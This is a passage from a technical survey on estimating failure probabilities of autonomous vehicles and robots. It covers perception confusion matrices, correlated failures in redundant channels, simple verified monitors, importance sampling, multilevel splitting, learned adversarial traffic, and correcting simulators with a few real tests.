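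Analysts can model a persistent cause of errors if they know what it is. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers built a separate confusion matrix for each group and calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft would stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it started on the line and pointing straight ahead.

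| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled data | 30.7% |

The pooled calculation treats the lighting as if it changed at random from one step to the next. Its result is adequate for someone who wants only the average over equal numbers of bright and dark runs, which is 29%. But it doesn't show that failure is 18 times more likely in the dark, or that not operating the system in the dark would remove most of the risk.

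Watson and colleagues also use the separate matrices to bound the risk when the order of conditions is unknown. They look for a set of starting positions such that, from any position in the set and under any condition, the vehicle fails with probability at most ε and otherwise stays within the set. The failure probability over any sequence of k conditions is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. Unusual clothing would be one of these conditions only if a developer had already noticed that the detector misses it.

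The alternative is to count whole encounters instead of frames. A tester records whether the detector missed the pedestrian in five consecutive frames at any point in the encounter, so dependence between frames within an encounter no longer matters. Supporting a bound of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 different pedestrians, which is quite feasible, but supporting 3.1 × 10^−7 takes nearly 10 million, which removes most of the reduction in testing that the model offered.

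### Uncertainty in the error rates

The entries in a confusion matrix are estimates. For example, TaxiNet never placed an aircraft on the right of the centre line when it was far to the left, but only 398 images showed an aircraft in that position. The basic model sets the probability of this mistake to zero, although the formula for failure-free evidence gives an upper bound of 0.75% at 95% confidence.

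Păsăreanu and colleagues used the program FACT to turn the image counts into a confidence interval for the system's failure probability. Within two hours, FACT could analyze at most three moves, and even then the researchers had to leave out every transition they had never observed. They could compare results with and without those transitions only over two moves, where including them made very little difference but increased the calculation time from 6 seconds to 141. Leaving them out could matter more over long runs, because rare transitions have more chances to affect the result.

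*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more practical method. It considers a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle and divides the car's distance from the obstacle into bins. Each bin has an interval of possible detection probabilities instead of a single estimate. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of stopping in time that the intervals allow.

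All the intervals have to be correct at once, so with 100 bins, 95% confidence overall requires 99.95% confidence in each interval. If the detector found the obstacle in all of 1,000 images in a bin, the upper limit on its miss rate would rise from 0.37% at 95% confidence to 0.83% at 99.95%. Narrower bins contain fewer images, which widens the intervals further. In wider bins, the detection rate changes more from the near edge to the far edge, so an average over the bin can be misleading. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the detection rate and enlarge each interval by the change the curve predicts across the bin. Their guarantee assumes that the curve does not understate this change.

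They tested the method on an artificial detector whose true detection rate they knew, with the car starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres a second. Their full method gave a range that contained the true safety probability at every bin width they tried. Without the enlargement, the range contained it only when the bins were very small, and the same was broadly true of an older method that used single estimates. However, the artificial detector detected or missed the obstacle independently at random in each frame, so the experiment could not reveal errors caused by persistent misses. For example, an interval of 1% to 3% for the overall miss rate does not account for a particular obstacle that the detector misses in every frame.

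Other successors bound the size of the error instead of estimating how often each wrong answer occurs. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the network's output as the true value plus an error. Conformal prediction uses the errors on a labelled sample to set a bound that will contain a new error from the same source with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Analysts then check that the controller keeps the vehicle safe for every error within the bound. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also favours this approach and argues that earlier work, including that of Watson and colleagues, offers no such guarantee for a finite sample.

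If the controller is safe for every sequence of errors within the bound, it does not matter whether those errors persist. The system can fail only if some error exceeds the bound during a run. If each of 100 frames has a 1% chance of such an error and nothing is known about how the frames depend on one another, the chance for the whole run could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Deriving the bound from whole runs avoids this problem but requires a sample of whole runs.

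### Two channels that fail together

Engineers often add a second channel in case the first one fails. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as a flooded cabinet or an ambiguous line in the specification. Shared causes then make both channels fail on one demand in 10,000, and the remaining failures coincide on less than one demand in a million. The total probability that both fail is 1.008 × 10^−4 per demand, about a hundred times the figure for independent channels. Eliminating every failure that affects only one channel would reduce this probability by less than 1%.

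For hardware, engineers can physically separate the channels and give them different power supplies. For software, they have had separate teams write programs to the same specification, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs.

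The versions were fairly reliable, failing on 0.07% of inputs on average. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on fewer than 200 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Butler and Finelli report that the experiment rejected independence at the 99% confidence level and that later experiments by other researchers confirmed this.

Teams that never speak to each other can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave the mathematics in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. For an input drawn from the operational profile, the probability that two separately written versions both fail is the average of θ², which equals

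(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard, so that the variance in difficulty is zero. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each team has a 10% chance of getting any one of them wrong, and that nobody fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs, but two versions fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence would predict. The result is the same as with the flooded cabinet, although the teams share only a difficult problem. For the same reason, networks trained on different data may both fail to detect a half-hidden pedestrian.

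Butler and Finelli object that testing cannot establish that failures are independent at the reliability levels where engineers most want to assume it. They consider three versions of a program that vote on each output, so the system fails if two are wrong together. Each version fails once in a million executions, and the program runs once a second. If failures are independent, the system's failure probability is about 1.1 × 10^−8 per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

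Even a long test may not show which figure is closer to the truth. Suppose that each version fails once in 10,000 hours and that coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of continuous testing would then have a 92% chance of producing no coincident failures. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10^−8 per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's cannot confirm independence where failures are rare, although they can refute it where failures are frequent.

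Redundancy is still useful despite this objection. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and both fail together once in 10,000, the pair is ten times more reliable than either channel alone. But the claimed gain has to be based on a measurement or a defensible argument, not on squaring the failure probability of one channel.

### Mobileye's case for testing sensors separately

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has relied on redundancy to reduce the driving needed for validation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out the argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They aim for one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and they consider three sensing subsystems that take a majority vote. Each makes a dangerous error with probability at most p, and any two make one together with probability at most c × p².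 The constant c is 1 if the errors are independent. There are three possible pairs, so the vote fails with probability at most

3cp².

If p is 10^−5 and c is 1, this is 3 × 10^−10, which is below the target. The paper concludes that the company can test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 examples instead of testing the whole system on a billion. Mobileye later promoted a two-part version called True Redundancy, in which one subsystem uses only cameras and the other uses only radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

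Mobileye's argument does not require perfect independence. With p at 10^−5, the vote meets the target as long as c is no more than about 3.3. Mobileye also gives physical reasons to expect a small c. Bad weather degrades cameras but affects radar much less, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Mobileye expects it to make the camera miss real objects and the lidar report objects that do not exist. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that diverse designs can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would, if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other.

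These reasons favour different sensors over three identical cameras, but they do not show that c is below 3.3. If only 1% of each subsystem's dangerous errors have a cause that affects all three, two subsystems fail together with a probability of at least 10^−7. Then c is at least 1,000, and the system misses its target by a factor of at least 100. Possible shared causes include mud thrown up by a lorry and an unusual object that nobody labelled in any training set.

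Measuring c directly would take three times as much driving as testing the whole system, because a company would need about nine billion hours to show at 95% confidence that two subsystems fail together less than 3.3 times in 10 billion hours. The company could instead check whether the radar worked during known camera failures. If it worked in all of 3,000 such cases, and the cases are typical, the radar fails in at most one camera failure in 1,000. This supports a joint probability of 10^−8, which improves on 10^−5 but is still 30 times too high for the claim.

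A pair of subsystems also needs a rule for disagreements. If the car brakes when either one reports an obstacle, it fails to brake for a real obstacle only when both miss it, but a false alarm from either is enough to stop the car. If each subsystem gives one false alarm in 10,000 miles, the pair would give about two over the same distance. Sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous, so a safety argument has to cover false alarms as well as missed obstacles.

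### A simple channel that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently. Their paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), considers a complex channel, A, backed by a much simpler one, B. In a car, A could be the learned driving system and B a safety monitor. If engineers have proved B correct, it will never fail. For B, the calculation therefore uses the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that at least one possible demand would make it fail.

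Let p be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and q the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(both fail) = q × P(A and B both fail, given that B is imperfect) ≤ q × P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) = q × p.

The inequality holds because the two channels cannot fail together more often than either one fails. The last step holds because B's design, faulty or not, was fixed before the demand arrived. For a known value of p, whether B has a fault does not affect which demand arrives or whether A can handle it.

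If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's failure probability is at most one in 100,000. This bound holds even if an imperfect B would fail on exactly the same demands as A, so it already accounts for the hard inputs that invalidated the calculation for two ordinary channels.

This product is also easier to support with evidence. A few thousand tests can establish p, and q depends on how simple B is and how thoroughly engineers have verified it. A q of 1% may be enough, whereas B's failure probability might have to be shown to be as low as one in a million. Even 1% is hard to support from experience alone, because a company would need about 300 monitors, verified in the same way and with no fault found in any of them, to reach 95% confidence.

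The argument does not require B to be perfect. Suppose q is instead the probability that B's failure probability exceeds some very low value ε. The system's failure probability is then at most p × q + ε, which is almost the same as p × q if ε is one in a billion.

The main remaining doubt concerns the assessor, who does not know p and q exactly. The argument above applies to fixed values, but the assessor has to average p × q over everything that might be true. If the same engineers wrote the requirements for both channels, a misunderstanding could make p and q high together, and multiplying the two average values would then give too low an answer. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that both channels are certain to fail. The bound becomes

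C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values for p and q in the remaining cases. With the numbers above, a C of one in 100,000 doubles the failure probability, and a C of one in 1,000 raises it about a hundredfold. This is deliberately harsh, since a few successful tests of A would rule out certain failure, unless the testers shared the misunderstanding and marked wrong answers as right. Shared causes thus return as a doubt about the assessor's knowledge, which expert review of the requirements can reduce but operating data cannot easily measure.

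The bound covers only failures to act when action is necessary. A monitor can also intervene unnecessarily, which adds risk. A perfect monitor would make neither error, but analysts need a separate estimate of the harm an imperfect one could do by stopping the car at the wrong moment.

### Checking the model of the world

The argument that a monitor is perfect is weaker if the monitor depends on machine learning. A program that brakes whenever an obstacle is too close can be short enough to verify completely, but it still needs the obstacles' positions as input. If those positions come from the same detector that the driving system uses, both channels fail when the detector misses a pedestrian, and the proof that the program is correct does not cover that failure.

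*Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) divides an autonomous system into perception, which builds an internal model of the surroundings, and action, which uses that model to plan what to do. If the model is accurate, conventionally engineered monitors can usually ensure that the actions are safe. The main task of assurance is then to show that the model is accurate, even though learned components interpret the sensor data.

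They propose that the system use its current model to predict the next sensor readings, rather than rebuild the model from each new set of readings, as is usual. A small difference between the predicted and actual readings means that the world is changing as expected, and the system makes a minor correction. A large difference means either that a sensor or its interpretation is wrong, or that something unexpected has happened, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. A higher-level process then has to determine which, and either disregard the readings or revise the model.

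This helps with some persistent errors. Once the model contains a pedestrian, it predicts that he will appear in the next frame. If the detector then misses him five times in a row, the system has five large prediction errors to investigate instead of five reports of an empty road. However, a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected is absent from the model, so the prediction and the report agree. In the earlier example, the one pedestrian in 1,000 whom the detector misses in every frame would produce no prediction error unless another kind of sensor detected him.

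The architecture does not produce a failure probability by itself. To calculate one, an analyst would have to estimate how often the model is dangerously wrong while its predictions still match the sensors. If the design works, such cases are rarer than ordinary detection errors, but they are harder to find because the system gives no sign of an error. A test team would need an independent record of what was on the road, for example from a second vehicle with better sensors or from people who review the recordings.

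## Estimating rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, a test team has a full record of what was on the road, because the program put it there. The team can also run whole encounters, so errors that persist from frame to frame affect the result if the simulator reproduces them.

To estimate a failure probability, a simulator needs a model of the environment, which calculates how vehicles move and react to one another, and a probability distribution, P, which specifies how often each scenario occurs. A scenario, x, consists of the starting positions and speeds and everything the other road users then do. Traffic simulators often build a scenario in small steps, drawing each driver's next manoeuvre from probabilities that depend on the current traffic. P(x) is the probability of the starting positions and speeds multiplied by the probabilities of the manoeuvres that follow.

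Analysts also need a measure of how dangerous each simulated run is. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the minimum time to collision during the run. The time to collision at a given moment is how long the car would take to hit something if nobody changed speed or direction. A run counts as a failure if the minimum falls below a chosen threshold. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a scenario drawn from P leads to a failure.

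### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw n scenarios from P and report the fraction that fail. As a fraction of p, the standard error of this estimate is

√((1 − p)/(np)),

which for rare failures is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A standard error of 10% therefore takes 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs. Even then, the estimate has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong by more than 10%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 384 million runs.

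Detailed simulations are too slow for estimating rare failures. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulating some 3,500 laps of a small test town took about 936 hours on several cloud servers. At that rate, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

### Importance sampling

Most simulated runs are uneventful and reveal little about how the system fails. With importance sampling, analysts draw scenarios from a different distribution, q, in which dangerous scenarios are more common, and then correct for the distortion. Each run receives a weight, W(x) = P(x)/q(x), the ratio of the scenario's true probability to its sampling probability. The estimate is

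p̂ = (1/n) Σ W(x_i) I(x_i),

where I(x_i) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not.

Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously in one encounter in 10,000, and that the driverless car crashes in 1% of these encounters and in no others. Its failure probability is one in a million. An analyst makes dangerous cut-ins occur in half of the simulated encounters, so each run with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have a cut-in and about 100 of those end in a crash. The estimate is

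(100 × 0.0002)/20,000 = 0.000001.

This is the right answer with a standard error of 10%, from 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

The ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities, but constructing it would require already knowing where all the failures are, so practical methods approximate it. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), an early application to driving, starts with a family of distributions and adjusts its parameters based on earlier runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a fast statistical approximation of the system to choose the next scenarios. Longer scenarios are harder because they involve more variables, and the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of variables. *Failure Probability Estimation for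 Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) therefore makes the sampling probabilities depend on the current state of the simulation.

### Failures that the sampling distribution misses

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to p over many repetitions, as long as q gives some probability to every scenario that can cause a failure. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose that the car in the example has a second fault, which makes it crash in one ordinary encounter in a million, so that its true failure probability is about two in a million. In 99% of runs, the 10,000 simulated encounters without a cut-in contain no such crash, and the estimate is about one in a million, half the true figure, with an apparent standard error of 10%. In the remaining 1%, a crash with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate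 to about one in 10,000, some fifty times too high. These rare overestimates offset the common underestimates when averaged over many runs.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that the usual check on precision can fail to detect that sampling has missed some failures. In their example, a single input follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the input is either very high or very low. The analyst knows only about the failures at high values and samples around them. With failures above 4 and below −3.6, the true failure probability is 1.9 × 10^−4. After 10,000 runs, the analyst would typically report 3.2 × 10^−5, a sixth of the true value, with a standard error of about 2%. More runs would only make the wrong answer look more precise, since the chance that any one run samples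 a value below −3.6 is about one in 70 trillion.

Arief and colleagues propose a method meant to give an upper bound on p. They first train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, even if it also contains some safe scenarios. They then find the most likely points in the different parts of that region and sample around all of them. A crude network makes the bound too high but not too low. However, the guarantee holds only if, whenever a scenario causes a failure, every scenario more extreme in all its variables does too. That is plausible when the danger is a car ahead braking harder, but not for every software fault. Liu and colleagues found a fault that left a car stuck in a roundabout only when another vehicle was in a particular position relative to it.

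### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris published in 1951, does not need a sampling distribution chosen in advance. Analysts divide the path to a crash into levels of increasing danger and estimate the probability of passing from each level to the next. If L is the minimum time to collision and the thresholds ℓ_1 > ℓ_2 > … > ℓ_K lead down to a crash, then

p = P(L < ℓ_1) × P(L < ℓ_2 | L < ℓ_1) × … × P(L < ℓ_K | L < ℓ_(K−1)).

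The analysts begin with, say, 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 with the shortest times to collision. The longest of these times becomes the first threshold. They copy the surviving runs and make small random changes to them, accepting only changes that keep the run below the threshold and preserve the true relative probabilities. Once they have 1,000 runs again, they keep the most dangerous tenth and repeat the process. If they reach crashes after six levels of one in ten, they estimate the failure probability as 0.1^6, or one in a million.

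Each level needs few runs because it involves an event that happens once in ten runs. If all the runs at each level were independent, a standard error of 10% would take 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total. In practice, analysts need more because altered copies resemble the runs they came from. Arief and colleagues knew of no proof that the method remains efficient once analysts account for this resemblance.

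*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) favours splitting for complex traffic, where importance weights become numerically unstable and failures often lie in several separate regions. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) measures danger by how close a car has come to breaking a formally stated traffic rule, rather than by time to collision, and reports better results than plain simulation or importance sampling. For image classifiers, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) ranks altered inputs by how close the network comes to misclassifying them.

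Splitting depends on failures being preceded by near misses. If a car crashes because its software freezes on an empty road, the runs look safe until the freeze, so analysts discard nearly all of them in favour of runs with tailgating and hard braking. Splitting still has the advantage of simulating crashes, whereas a curve fitted to near misses has to extrapolate to them.

### Learned adversarial traffic

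*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) uses a neural network to choose the sampling distribution. Most of the simulated vehicles follow a traffic model built from recordings of ordinary driving in Michigan. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle will make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Because the program records this probability, it can calculate the weight of each run. Altering only one vehicle's behaviour at a few moments keeps the weights from becoming too uneven.

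The network learns by trial and error, with a score that rises as the variance of the crash estimate falls. Nearly all driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes, so the researchers removed the uncritical moments, more than 99% of the total, from the training data. When the network learned from traffic that it controlled itself, it underestimated the crash rate. Its training data lacked the crashes that would follow from manoeuvres it never made, and it could raise its score by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. The final version therefore learns from traffic with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment.

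The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. Plain simulation needs about 30 crashes for this.

| Test | Plain simulation | Learned traffic | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
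| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the first test, Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million plain runs. The car crashed in 0.32% of the runs with learned traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in plain simulation. After weighting, the rates for each type and severity of crash agreed with the plain results within the precision of the estimates. This is strong evidence that the weighting works, but it does not show that the crash rate would be right on a real road, because both sets of runs used the same traffic model. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean agreement with that model.

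For the track tests, the researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving software package, among virtual vehicles whose positions the test system sent to the car. The much larger speedups in testing should be treated with caution. With the full traffic model, the tests would still have taken about 10,000 laps, so the researchers substituted a simpler one. Nobody could drive the 25 million laps needed to check the estimate. A failure that the learned traffic causes in 1% of laps would have a 21% chance of never appearing in 156 laps, and the estimate would then omit it.

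### A simulated crash rate from 2026

Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, applied a related method to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the software. They estimated 3.01 × 10^−3 crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. At that rate, plain simulation would produce about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles. The result is therefore informative about Autoware, but it does not test the method on the very rare failures for which analysts need it most.

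The comparison with human drivers requires realistic traffic. In the simulated town, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated drivers who sometimes briefly ignore a nearby vehicle. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of these errors until the crashes matched the real statistics, so the agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it appears. Frequent short lapses and rare long ones might produce the same number of crashes but expose a driverless car to different dangers.

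The researchers also gave the driving software the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the estimate excludes crashes that begin when the software fails to detect a pedestrian. They suggest adding simulated sensor data. They also mention world models, generative models that can produce realistic driving scenes, as a possible way to narrow the gap between simulation and real driving.

Another difficulty is that the method chooses dangerous manoeuvres by predicting which ones would cause a crash, using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. If the car fails in situations that human drivers handle easily, the method will not necessarily sample those situations more often.

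### Searching for failures and estimating their frequency

Many simulation methods look for failures without estimating how often they would occur. Liu and colleagues ran both this kind of test and the kind that estimates frequency. In their competency test, Autoware.Universe faced 14 kinds of situation, with more hard cases than easy ones, and passed only six of the 14. It collided in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossed the street away from a crossing. That percentage depends on which cases were chosen, so it does not estimate the risk to people on the road.

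A search for failures can be more useful to developers than a crash rate because it finds specific faults they can fix. Autoware's developers, for example, fixed the roundabout fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. The number of failures found is weaker evidence for a safety case, because it depends partly on how hard the testers looked. Even a search that finds no failures cannot bound the failure probability unless the testers know how much of the true distribution they covered.

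Recent generative models are mostly used for this kind of search. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) reports the fraction of generated runs that end in a collision. This fraction measures how efficiently the generator finds crashes, not how safe the car is. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also measures whether the generated crashes match the common types and cover the full variety of possible crashes. Checking for variety matters because generators can miss whole groups of failures. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), crashes with vehicles from the north were so frequent in the training data for an intersection that the model missed crashes with vehicles from other directions. The researchers had to train a separate model for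 each direction.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a system that aims to make simulated crashes more realistic. It finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. Earlier generators often left out drivers' last-moment attempts to avoid a collision, which made the crashes too aggressive. More realistic crashes improve the search for failures, but estimating a failure probability from them still requires the weight P(x)/q(x), and crash data alone do not show how often similar scenes pass without a crash.

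### Wrong frequencies and missing scenarios

As with an operational profile, an error in the assumed frequency of dangerous scenarios carries over to the estimated failure probability, and running the simulation for longer does not correct it. In the cut-in example, if dangerous cut-ins occur once in 5,000 encounters instead of the assumed once in 10,000, every weight is half what it should be, and so is the estimate.

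Dangerous behaviour is rare in recorded traffic, so its frequency is hard to estimate accurately. For the competency test, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of driving data. A manoeuvre that occurs in one in 10,000 cut-ins would appear about once in this sample. If it did appear once, its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,100 to one in 460,000. Accelerated simulation reduces the number of runs needed, but someone still has to measure how often the dangerous scenarios occur.

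Small errors also compound, because the probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a crash requires ten successive manoeuvres and the model underestimates the probability of each by 10%, the estimated crash probability is only about a third of the true value.

When recordings are too few to show how often extreme behaviour occurs, its estimated frequency depends on the distribution the modeller assumes. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), simulations that used a normal distribution significantly underestimated the crash rate, while those that used a power law, under which extreme behaviour is less rare, gave a rate that did not differ significantly from the real one. Under a normal distribution, for example, a driver deviates from the average by more than five standard deviations in a given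 direction about once in 3.5 million occasions. If drivers really do so once in 100,000, any crash that depends on such a deviation is 35 times as likely as the model implies.

A scenario missing from the model, like a condition missing from an operational profile, contributes nothing to the estimate, however many runs the analysts make. Suppose a car fails once in a million simulated encounters, but one encounter in 100,000 on real roads involves something the simulator cannot produce, such as a mattress falling from a lorry, and the car crashes in a tenth of these. The true failure probability is then two in a million, but a billion more runs would only narrow the margin of error around one in a million. Analysts can use real tests to correct some of a simulator's errors statistically, but 1,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of including such an encounter.

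Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly covers the shape of the road and the moving objects on it, which are two of the six layers in a standard scheme for describing driving conditions. The other layers include weather and temporary changes such as roadworks. The researchers expect that large-scale recordings would allow them to add more of these layers.

Analysts can use recordings of real traffic to limit how much the model could be missing. If a fraction m of encounters contains something outside the model, the true failure probability is at most the simulated one plus m, even if the car fails in every such encounter. Showing with 95% confidence that m is at most one in a million takes about 3 million recorded encounters, all of which the simulator could have produced. Testing the car directly would take as many encounters to show that its failure probability is within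 the same limit. The recordings can come from ordinary cars with human drivers, which makes them cheaper and safer to collect, but someone has to decide whether each one fits the model.

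## Correcting a simulator with a few real tests

A simulator can include every relevant scenario and still get the outcomes wrong. Its tyres may grip too well or its images may be too clean, so the system fails more often on the road than in simulation. Engineers can measure this error by running some cases both in reality and in the simulator. They then use the average difference to correct the results of the other simulations.

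### Adding back the average error

Survey statisticians have long used this idea to combine a cheap prediction for everyone with expensive interviews of a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, generalised it to predictions from any machine-learning system. A simulator can play the same part. Testers run n cases both ways and record the real outcome Y_i and the simulated outcome f(X_i), counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. They run N further cases only in the simulator. The estimated failure probability is

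θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_j) + (1/n) Σ [Y_i − f(X_i)],

where the first sum covers the simulated-only cases and the second covers the pairs.

Suppose a robot fails in 6% of 100,000 simulated runs. In 500 other cases run both in reality and in the simulator, it fails 50 times in reality and 32 times in the simulator. The simulator produced 18 fewer failures, a shortfall of 3.6% of the 500 cases, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 3.6% = 9.6%.

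The estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulator is. If the simulator's true average failure rate is s and the real one is p, the first term averages s and the second averages p − s. Their sum averages p for any value of s. A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise, as the variance shows:

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

With many simulations the first term is negligible, and the precision depends on how much the difference between real and simulated outcomes varies from case to case. Suppose that in the example the real and simulated robots both failed in 30 cases, only the real one failed in 20, and only the simulated one failed in 2. The 95% confidence interval is then 9.6% plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. The 500 real tests alone would give 10% plus or minus 2.6 points, and it would take about 1,050 real tests to match the narrower interval without simulation.

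### Scaling the correction

Control variates are an older technique for reducing the variance of an estimate by using a second, correlated quantity. Here the second quantity is the simulated outcome, which testers multiply by a factor β before making the correction. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best β, and show that it gives a variance of

(Var(Y)/n) × [1 − ρ² N/(N + n)],

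where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. If N is much larger than n, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the real tests alone. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 1 − 0.64 = 36%, so 100 real tests do the work of 100/0.36, or about 278. With only 900 further simulations, they do the work of 236.

| Correlation | Remaining variance | Value of 100 real tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
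| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 278 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 1,026 |

Without the factor β, a weakly correlated simulator can make the estimate less precise than real tests alone. If real and simulated outcomes vary equally and have correlation ρ, the plain correction leaves 2(1 − ρ) of the variance of the estimate from real tests alone. That is 40% at a correlation of 0.8, but more than 100% at any correlation below 0.5.

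In theory, the best β never makes the estimate worse, because a useless simulator would get a β of zero. But testers have to estimate β from the same few real tests. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed outcomes and unlimited simulations, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 real tests and 0.10 for 100. Real data can require more tests than this formula suggests. On a protein-structure data set with a correlation of 0.81, the method needed at least 10 labelled examples to help, while the formula gives four. When the researchers used the same 20 examples to choose β and to calculate the estimate, their confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Choosing β on one half of the data and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves, gave more reliable intervals.

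### Savings for cars and robots

Luo and colleagues, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, tested control variates on real driving. Their simulator reconstructs recorded drives, so each real drive has a simulated counterpart. They used 138 paired drives through intersections and 781 further simulations to estimate how close the car came, on average, to another vehicle. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%, making it as precise as an estimate from 807 real drives alone. The number of simulations limited the gain. With unlimited simulations and the same correlation, the 138 drives would have given the precision of nearly 14,000.

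The correlation is probably this high largely because of the measure chosen. The closest distance depends mostly on where the other vehicles were, which the simulator copies from the recording. It may be much harder to reproduce whether a car detects an unusual pedestrian. Luo and colleagues also limit their method to averages and leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

They had less success with a four-legged robot, which they tested on how closely it followed speed commands. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, so the simulator barely helped. They then used 50 of their 200 real tests to train a network that predicted the real result from the command and the simulated result, which raised the correlation to 0.62. That left 150 tests for the estimate itself, and its variance fell by only about 6%. The paper equates this with 38% more real tests,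 but because variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, a 6% reduction is equivalent to only about 6% more tests.

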